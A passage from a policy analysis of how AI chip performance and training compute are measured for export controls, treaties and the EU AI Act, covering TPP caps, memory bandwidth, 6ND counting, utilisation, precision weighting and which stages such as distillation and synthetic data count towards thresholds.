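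The rule also caps volume. The aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from its first American sales. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the cap amounts to half as many chips. The cap rises with American sales, so once Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American users, it could export half a million to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so it could not be exported under this rule.

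The third rule covers renting. Chinese companies had been using American chips in other countries' data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The threshold also covers companies from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and capacity at linked sites is added together. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the covered chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Only the part of the data centre that these companies can use counts. An operator also needs authorisation to start renting out chips already in place in this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

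Dividing the threshold of 12 million TPP by the H100's 15,840 gives 758, which ChinaTalk rounds to 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need about a decade for a training run of 10^26 operations. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion rule's exception for small orders would have let a company import more than twice as much without a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s in clusters suitable for frontier training, about 1,600 times the threshold. Uncertainty about the exact conversion will therefore hardly affect which of the large sites need a licence. It could matter to a small provider, because a customer with 250 B300s is over the limit by TPP but would be well under 760 H100-equivalents in Epoch's 8-bit terms.

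### What peak arithmetic omits

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate that the new threshold equals about 750 "H100 or H200 chips". The two chips have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and 43% more memory bandwidth. Customers pay for the extra memory and bandwidth because they improve performance on actual workloads.

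The H20 shows how large the difference can be. The first American export controls, in October 2022, set thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. In 2023, BIS dropped the threshold for links and relied on processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, or 15% of the H100's, but keeps the H100's fast links and has better memory, with 96 gigabytes running at 4,000 gigabytes per second, against 3,350 for the H100.

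Suppose a developer runs a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, which takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. On an H100, the reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds at peak. On an H20, they take 17.5 and 0.47 milliseconds. Both chips can do the arithmetic while they read, so the reading time determines the speed, and the H20 is almost a fifth faster.

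The H100 regains the lead when it serves many people at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each user, so adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading of parameters. By the same rough calculation, the H100 becomes the faster chip at about 45 simultaneous users. But each user also needs memory for the conversation so far, and the chip must read that too. With the model loaded, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left for this and an H20 has 26. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, as do AI agents that work through large amounts of text. Training applies the same parameters to many thousands of tokens at a time, so it needs far more arithmetic for each byte read, which favours the H100.

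A limit in TPP consequently allows very different amounts of memory bandwidth, depending on the chips a party chooses. These are the numbers for 12 million TPP:

| Chip | TPP each | Chips allowed | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 757 | 2,500 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 757 | 3,600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 | 20,300 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1,600 |

The H20s have eight times the bandwidth of the H100s. The November rule counts only chips covered by existing controls, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the thresholds in those controls, so the H20s might not count towards the 12 million.

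Links between chips matter most when a job is too large for one chip. Training spreads a model over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly exchange results and wait for one another. The links are slower than memory; in a server with eight B200s, according to ChinaTalk, memory delivers a total of 64 terabytes per second and the links deliver 14.4. Each additional chip adds its full TPP to the total, but the chips spend more time waiting, so useful speed rises by less.

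ChinaTalk compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidiana has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest kind, closely connected in a few data centres. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are frontier chips, scattered over several clusters, and nearly 6.5 million are weak ones such as the H20 or repurposed general-purpose hardware. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train the next generation of frontier models and Huaweiopolis cannot, because of its chips' precision and memory and the links between them.

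The argument about links is convincing, because Huaweiopolis would have to coordinate more than four times as many chips over slower connections. The argument about precision also holds, since older chips gain nothing from 4-bit work. The argument about memory is weaker, at least for H20s. If all 6.5 million weak chips were H20s, Huaweiopolis would have more than twice Nvidiana's total memory bandwidth. It could serve an existing model to very many users, even if it couldn't train the next one. Two countries with equal totals may therefore each be ahead in a different activity, and a treaty that declared them equal could leave both dissatisfied.

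Software is the hardest factor to quantify among those that peak performance leaves out. Peak performance assumes that programs keep all of a chip's arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's customers can use software tuned over many years, while a newer chip with the same rating may do much less useful work until its software is as well tuned.

### Measuring inference directly

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips, two factors that peak speed leaves out. The index scores chips in GB300-equivalents, according to *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026).

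The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in one specified job. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes this job as a model acting as an agent, with 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new tokens to process per request. A GB300 is worth eight H200s on this job, compared with 2.5 by 8-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP. Someone who replaces H200s with GB300s under the same TPP cap can therefore run roughly twice as many agents.

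The difference also appears in worldwide totals. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the inference capacity and 50% of the peak speed. An agreement that capped growth in peak speed at 2.6-fold a year would not have limited this growth in inference capacity.

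This gap may shrink. Epoch calculates that the gain from the H200 to the GB300 was unusually large, and that the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200, will multiply inference capacity per GPU by about 2.2. The index also leaves out software. When Epoch checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

### The case for a single public number

Peak speed has a practical advantage over measures of useful performance. Anyone can calculate TPP from a chip's published specification, and the result doesn't depend on who owns the chip or change after it is sold. An index of useful performance depends on the workload chosen, and each party to a treaty would have reason to argue for one on which its rival's chips do well, so that those chips count for more.

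The choice can greatly change the result. In results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026, a Vera Rubin rack produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, the same type of system produced 804, though each user received an answer about five times as fast. Nexithon Technologies points out that both numbers are real. A negotiator would have to choose one of them, or a number in between, and then do the same for every other chip and type of model. ChinaTalk objects to counting operations per second but calls it perhaps the best metric of comparison for now.

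This is a good argument against putting a complicated index in a treaty, but a weaker one against adding a second number from the datasheet. The January 2026 rule is evidence that a regulator can add one. It limits memory bandwidth alongside TPP and requires applicants to state the chip's memory capacity, link bandwidth and peak power. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. To avoid a gap between its definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires exporters to count any bandwidth to memory as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as link bandwidth.

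To cap a whole fleet, parties could compare each chip with an H100 by TPP and by memory bandwidth, and count it at the higher of the two ratios. A B300 would still count as 3.8 H100s. An H20 would count as 1.2 instead of 0.15, so a limit of 758 H100-equivalents would allow about 630 H20s instead of 5,070. An owner who wanted H20s for training could fairly object that the rule counts bandwidth that training barely uses. TPP alone is probably good enough for an agreement that covers only training runs. If the parties also worry about how many AI agents the other side can run, leaving out memory would be a serious mistake.

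## Operations carried out and utilisation

A chip's specification gives its peak performance, but developers usually have to estimate how many operations a training run takes, either from the model or from the hardware. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, the model-based estimate is 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying the total chip time by the chips' peak performance gives 1.1 × 10^26. A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore allow the run under the model-based estimate but not under the hardware-based one.

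### Counting from the model

The standard formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People in the field call it "6ND".

Two of the six operations per parameter are used in the forward calculation and four in the backward calculation, which goes back through the layers. Those four come from two matrix multiplications, each as large as the forward one. In the first, the chip computes how the model's error depends on the layer's inputs, because the preceding layer needs that result. In the second, it computes how the error depends on each parameter, to adjust it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, calculated its totals the same way, tripling the operation count of the forward calculation to include the backward calculation.

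If a developer freezes some parameters while training the rest, the gradients for the frozen parameters don't need to be calculated, so each one takes four operations per token. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) point this out in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the total Meta reports.

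Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers (programs that measure what a model computes) count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two. A developer who relied on such a profiler would report 1.9 × 10^25 operations for Llama.

The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total. But the cost of attention per token grows with the length of the text, while the rest stays the same. In the standard design, attention adds a fraction of roughly

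sequence length ÷ (12 × width)

where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. On sequences of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, attention adds about 4%. On sequences of 131,072 tokens it adds 67%.

Meta used about 5% of its tokens to train Llama on long texts. Erben and colleagues made a more detailed calculation that accounts for this and got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7% more than the simple formula, 6ND, gives. They consider 6ND good enough for most purposes, and it is for Llama. But if Meta had used the longest sequences throughout training, 6ND would have missed 40% of the operations. Erben and colleagues recommend more detailed formulas if training moves mainly to sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

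Detailed counts also differ. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% above 6ND rather than 4%, probably because NVIDIA includes comparisons with later tokens, whose results the training program discards. Counted this way, all of Llama's training would come to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations.

### Counting from the hardware

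The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation, as in the identity given earlier. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the chips would have carried out 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time.

The Llama Team reports that its chips ran below their peak, with utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in the stage with the longest sequences. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41% because dividing the same batch of text among more groups of chips gave each group less to do at a time.

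Those percentages apply only while the run was in progress, and it often stopped. In one 54-day period it was interrupted 466 times. Of those interruptions, 419 were unexpected, mostly due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, Meta maintained useful training for more than 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives 37%, and 37% of the peak total is 4.1 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly the detailed count from the model. The closeness of the match is partly luck, since both percentages are rough, but it suggests that the two methods can agree well when a developer publishes good data.

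| Way of counting Llama 3.1 405B | Operations |
|---|---|
| 6ND, with a multiplication and its addition as one operation | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 6ND plus attention to earlier tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 6ND plus attention to all tokens | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours at 16-bit peak | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Chip-hours at 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^26 |

Meta trained the model using 16-bit numbers, so the last row would apply only under a rule that always uses a chip's fastest rated speed.

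An agreement could reasonably define its limit by peak, meaning the most operations a party's chips could carry out in the time it held them. Invoices and cluster records show how long that was, and nobody would have to argue about utilisation. But the same limit would allow different parties different amounts of training. Language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% utilisation, according to Erben and colleagues, so a company at the top of that range could do three times as much training as one at the bottom. A peak limit would also reward engineering that keeps chips busy, because a party could then train a larger model within the limit. Under a limit on operations carried out, better engineering would only make the run faster and cheaper.

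An agreement must specify whether its limit counts the operations carried out or the operations the chips could have performed at peak. A developer that read "10^26 operations" as operations carried out, and matched Llama's overall efficiency, could use about 81 million H100-hours. A rival that read it as peak operations would accuse the developer of cheating after 28 million.

### Utilisation within a run

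Engineers use "utilisation" for several different fractions. Meta's paper uses model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations that the model's forward and backward calculations require, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of operations the chips actually carried out, including any they repeated.

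The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the chip needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter from six to eight. If model utilisation were 40%, hardware utilisation would then be 53%.

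Meta avoided recomputing activations for sequences of 8,192 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek did it only for a few steps that take little compute when training its V3 model. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lets developers leave recomputed activations out of their totals. That is sensible for a measure of capability, because the repeated steps don't make the model better, and a developer with less memory would otherwise report more compute for an identical model. But if an agreement relied on a meter on the chips, the meter could record a third more operations than an honest developer declared.

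| Term | Numerator | Denominator | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model utilisation (MFU) | Operations the model requires | Peak operations in the same time | 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Hardware utilisation (HFU) | All operations carried out, including repeats | Peak operations in the same time | 53% if MFU is 40% and the chips repeat the whole forward pass |
| Effective training time | Time spent on useful training | Elapsed time | Over 90% for Llama 3.1 405B |
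| "GPU utilisation" in monitoring software | Time during which any program is running on the chip | Elapsed time | Can be near 100% while MFU is 40% |
| Fleet utilisation | Chips in use | Chips installed | 20% in an estimate for China |

The Commission's hardware formula includes "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. A developer who took the figure from ordinary monitoring software could easily report more than double the true amount of compute. The exclusion of recomputed steps implies that the formula needs model utilisation, but the guidelines do not say so explicitly, which would have taken only one more sentence.

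### Fleet utilisation

Fleet utilisation measures how much of a company's or country's installed hardware is in use at all. A chip that runs efficiently when in use can still be idle because it has no customer, needs repair or lacks a power connection.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how much an estimate of installed compute can depend on assumptions about utilisation. Working from workloads, it estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. It assumes that inference chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. For training, it divides an estimated 298 million H100-hours a year by the hours for which a training cluster is available (four months a year, at 80%), which adds another 128,000. The total is about 558,000.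 It assumes that this is 20% of everything installed, which gives an estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents in China.

ChinaTalk estimates that each additional percentage point of fleet utilisation lowers the national total by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents. This is an average over its plausible range of 10% to 30%, across which the total falls from 5.6 million to 1.9 million. The change per point is about 500,000 near 10% utilisation and about 140,000 near 20%. A separate ChinaTalk estimate based on chip supplies, 2.7 million, only weakly confirms the total at 20% utilisation, because 15% would have given 3.7 million and ChinaTalk based its choice of 20% on conversations and commonly proposed ranges.

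The meaning of the 20% also changes during the calculation. ChinaTalk describes it as the share of the fleet operating at a given moment, but applies it to a figure that already includes idle time. By its own numbers, about 271,000 chips are at work at an average moment, less than a tenth of the estimated 2.8 million. If 20% of the fleet were operating at any moment, the estimate would fall to about 1.4 million. Negotiators would face the same difficulty if they tried to work out a rival's yearly operations from its chips, or its chips from its yearly operations.

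Low fleet utilisation also weakens a commitment that counts only operations. A country with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 20% of them in use at 40% model utilisation, carries out about 7 × 10^27 16-bit operations a year. It could more than double that by using half the fleet, without acquiring more chips. A rival worried about a sudden breakout would also want a limit on hardware.

### DeepSeek-V3: active parameters and 8-bit training

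Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all its parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

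6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. With all the parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The first figure is the right one for operations carried out, because the chips do no multiplications for experts that a token isn't routed to. Common practice is to use active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does so when it compares the training compute of many open models. For Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, it gets 1.3 × 10^24 operations. The total parameter count would give 4.1 × 10^25.

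The Commission's guidelines define the parameter count in 6ND as the total, but they offer the formula only for some dense models. For other models, they give a more general rule that multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so the result depends on active parameters.

Counting only 37 billion of a mixture-of-experts model's 671 billion parameters may understate its capability, since all of them store what it has learned. But parties to an agreement that uses operations as its unit have accepted that better designs will get more capability from the same number of operations.

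DeepSeek-V3 is also a hard case for the hardware method. DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers and kept a few sensitive parts, including attention and the output layer, at 16 or 32 bits. Pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800s, which match the H100's arithmetic speed. The total at peak therefore depends on the precision chosen:

| Way of counting DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Operations |
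|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at 16-bit peak | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at 8-bit peak | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Two of these figures are below the EU threshold and two are above it.

For the same chips doing the same work, dividing the first row by the second gives a model utilisation of 35%, and dividing it by the third gives 17%. Neither denominator is exact for a run that mixes precisions. If nine tenths of the operations used 8-bit numbers, the chips' combined peak would be about 1,800 trillion operations per second, and utilisation would be 19%.

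The danger is mixing the two. Someone who assumed a typical utilisation of 35% and multiplied it by the 8-bit peak would get 6.6 × 10^24, twice the real amount. Erben and colleagues accept this kind of overestimate in one case. When jobs at different precisions share a chip and the developer cannot separate them, they recommend using the peak for the shortest numbers, because for a risk threshold it is better to estimate too high than too low. That makes sense for a trigger, but a company under a cap would object to losing half its allowance because of how it shares its chips.

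### Whether an 8-bit operation counts as one

Precision affects a count made from the model only if the rules weight operations by precision. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives the same advice and applies it to whole-number (integer) operations as well as floating-point ones.

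MIRI's draft treaty has a more complicated rule. It counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number in the format used, whichever is higher. If "equivalent" means in proportion to bit length, as in TPP, the possible rules give each operation the following weight:

| Rule | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count (Commission, Frontier Model Forum) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
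| 16-bit equivalents only | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whichever is higher (MIRI's draft) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle rule would create a large loophole, because a developer could cut its count almost in half by moving from 16 to 8 bits. DeepSeek's experiments suggest the model would perform almost as well. DeepSeek trained each of two smaller models twice, once mainly at 8 bits and once at 16, on about a trillion tokens per run. The training loss (the model's prediction error) differed by less than 0.25%. Erben and colleagues report that a 32-bit model is only marginally better than a 16-bit one trained with the same number of operations. If operations at these precisions produce nearly equal capability, a limit meant to restrain capability should count them equally.

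MIRI's draft avoids the loophole and counts each operation on numbers longer than 16 bits as more than one operation. For today's large training runs, this gives practically the same total as a raw count, since developers do little of the heavy arithmetic at 32 bits. The wording would still need to specify how to convert 32-bit operations, and whether the comparison applies to each operation or to the whole run. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units are about 15 times slower at 32 bits than the chip's peak at 16 bits, so a conversion based on speed could count a 32-bit operation as 15 instead of 2. Suppose 80% of a run's operations use 8 bits and 20% use 32. Converting each operation separately, with 32-bit operations counted as 2, gives a total 20% above the raw count, while comparing the two totals for the whole run gives no increase.

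It is less settled how to count operations on numbers shorter than 8 bits, because DeepSeek's evidence does not cover them. If each 4-bit operation turns out to contribute less to a model, a raw count will overstate the compute of models trained that way. This would inconvenience developers but would not help them evade a limit.

Model designs that avoid multiplication could complicate the count. In the BitNet family, each parameter takes only a few possible values, so simple additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by a 38-fold energy saving. But saving energy is different from performing fewer operations, and the adjustment fits poorly with their own advice to count every operation equally. It would reduce the reported compute of a run of 10^26 operations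 to 2.7 × 10^24. A rule that counts integer operations, as the Forum's does, would still include the additions. The EU's threshold is more likely to miss them, because the AI Act refers specifically to floating-point operations.

### How much error the Commission permits

Developers in the EU may use either method, or any other, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must record their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this leeway because developers have to make some estimates before training is finished.

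Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it allows more over-reporting than under-reporting. If a training run actually used 10^25 operations, a developer could report anything from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 and stay within the margin. The guidelines ask for the developer's best judgement, so they don't permit deliberate under-reporting, but an auditor would find it hard to prove.

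A 30% margin is generous for well-documented runs. The three counts of Llama that differ only in their treatment of attention are within 15% of one another. For other models, the choice of method alone can change the result by the whole margin or more. Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough data, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread.

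One of the Commission's examples suggests that the error can be far larger when the developer has to guess utilisation. "Model H" has one billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. To reach that total by 6ND, a model of this size would need 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest training set that *UberWeb* lists. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* gives nine trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^22 operations, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. The 50% assumption was a poor guess, perhaps because so small a model left the chips mostly idle, or because the hours include other work, such as running larger models for it to learn from.

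The guidelines' test for when 6ND is reliable doesn't work as written. A footnote says that attention is negligible if the parameter count is well above one twelfth of the context length in tokens. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, so every language model of interest passes easily. The footnote seems to use the parameter count where it should use the model's width. Llama's width of 16,384 is only modestly above 11,000, which is why attention adds so much computation on long texts.

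These flaws matter less when training compute is used as a trigger, which is how the Frontier Model Forum envisages using it until better measures of capability mature. They matter more under a cap, because a party could plan to use the whole 30%.

Requiring both methods would make that harder. Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate both and report the harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. For Llama, with utilisation assumed at 40%, the two estimates are 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.4 × 10^25, and the harmonic mean is 4.1 × 10^25. However, the harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, so a developer could hold the result down by understating either one. For a cap, taking the higher estimate would be safer unless the developer can explain the gap.

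## Which computation belongs to a training run

A developer has to decide which computation to include before it can use either counting method. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to train one model, has that model write training text for a second, and then uses 10^24 operations to train the second. If the first model's training counts towards the second, the second model's total is eleven times as large.

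The boundary of a training run mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, an article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since moved much more computation into other stages.

The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) extends this to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

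### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Pre-training counts under every definition because it produces most of the finished model's knowledge. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, also belongs in the total because it adjusts the same parameters. Fine-tuning used to add little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 operations, about 1% of the number used in pre-training.

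Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model generates attempts as well as learning from them. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes six. If the model learns from every attempt, generation adds a third to the computation used for learning. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten, generation takes more than three times as much computation as learning.

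A rule that counted only updates to the parameters would leave out the computation used to generate training data. By one set of published figures, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so the rule would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues, who give these figures, count the self-play because the games reflected the program's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

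Even a complete count gives every operation the same weight, although some improve a model more than others. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The Epoch AI article estimates that o1's additional training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. This is a best guess, because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. o1 also reasons for longer before it answers. Still, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have improved the score very little. A compute threshold based on pre-trained models will therefore miss some equally capable models that had less pre-training and more reinforcement learning.

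Many developers also train separate reward models to score the main model's attempts. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train these reward models. The Epoch AI article objects that the quality of the scores largely determines what the main model learns.

### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. According to the Epoch AI article, generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, a Microsoft model known for relying heavily on synthetic data.

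The Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data if the data is private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten. Public synthetic data is exempt, since a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text.

Erben and colleagues would prefer not to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, although they concede that the recital suggests counting it. Once generated, the data can be used to train any model, much like text written by people, and an auditor can't easily tell the two apart. They also object to treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. Records would be hard to keep as well, because a developer may generate many datasets, mix them, drop some and use the rest for several models. Read literally,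 the Commission's rule could even require a company that trained on its chatbot's private conversations with customers to count the computation it used to answer them.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", raises the same problem on a larger scale. The student often learns by matching the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token. DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Counting only the student's training compute would omit the much larger amount used to train the teacher.

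*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what it calls the "distillation loophole". V3 learned partly from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the cost of training R1.

The Commission's draft guidelines counted the training of teacher models, as Casper and colleagues noted with approval, but the final text exempts it. A developer must still count the computation used to generate the teacher's private output, and must count the teacher's training if it initializes the new model with the teacher's parameters. A company with a very large internal model therefore has a reason to transfer its abilities through outputs rather than parameters.

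Another part of the guidelines may narrow this gap. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to separate. If a student model counts as a later version of its teacher, it shares the teacher's legal status. But a student with its own large pre-training run would probably count as a new model.

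Counting the teacher's training compute also causes problems. If one teacher trains ten students, adding its full compute to each student's total counts the same work ten times. Dividing that compute among the students lets a developer reduce each student's total by making more students. If the teacher belongs to another company, its training compute may be secret. Erben and colleagues add that nobody can reliably measure how much of a model's capability came from another model.

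The original version of New York's RAISE Act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. Coverage of the distilled "student" model depended on its "teacher" being a frontier model, so nobody had to add the two models' compute together. But the definition included only smaller models with capabilities similar or equivalent to the teacher's, so it was open to dispute whether the act covered a student that was as large as its teacher or somewhat weaker.

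### Failed runs, experiments and merged models

When a training run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the final model reflects the computation done before the copy was saved, but not the computation lost between the save and the crash. Abandoned runs, and the hundreds of small experiments that come before a large run, are harder to classify. They don't contribute directly to the final parameters, but the developer learns from them how to train the model well.

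The Commission exempts computation that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion, arguing that experiments add to general knowledge rather than to one particular model. The exemption is reasonable, since assigning an experiment's computation to whichever model comes next would be arbitrary. But it can conflict with the rule on rejected samples. A developer that generates ten batches of synthetic data and uses the best could describe the other nine as failed experiments, which are exempt, or as rejected samples, which count.

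Casper and colleagues would count the computation used on discarded branches of a project, because a developer could otherwise omit a substantial part of the project's work. Their rule is harder to evade, but it would discourage research, including research that makes training more efficient.

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one, for example by averaging them. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on a base model, makes four specialised versions at 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the base is counted once, but 2.6 × 10^25 if it is counted for each version, which would put the merged model over the EU threshold without any additional training. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which is right because the developer did that computation only once.

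They are more lenient when a developer assembles a mixture-of-experts model from separately trained models. If ten models took 10^25 operations each, they would record the largest figure, 10^25, rather than the 10^26 total, because the combined model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The Commission counts the compute behind all pre-existing parameters that a developer integrates, which would give 10^26 and is the safer choice for a cap.

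### When another company modifies a model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model released by another takes on a provider's duties if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat small and large models differently.

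A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. The limit for modifying Llama is therefore almost four times higher for a company that knows or can estimate the original figure.

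The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold of one-third of the original compute as a high bar that most modifiers will never reach. The rule is based on the assumption that a modification this large changes a model significantly, but much smaller ones can too. The additional training behind o1 probably used less than a tenth of the original compute, so another company could have done it without becoming a provider. Three companies in succession could each add 30% of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, and all stay below the threshold. Regulators could still intervene, because the one-third criterion is only indicative.

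### The definitions side by side

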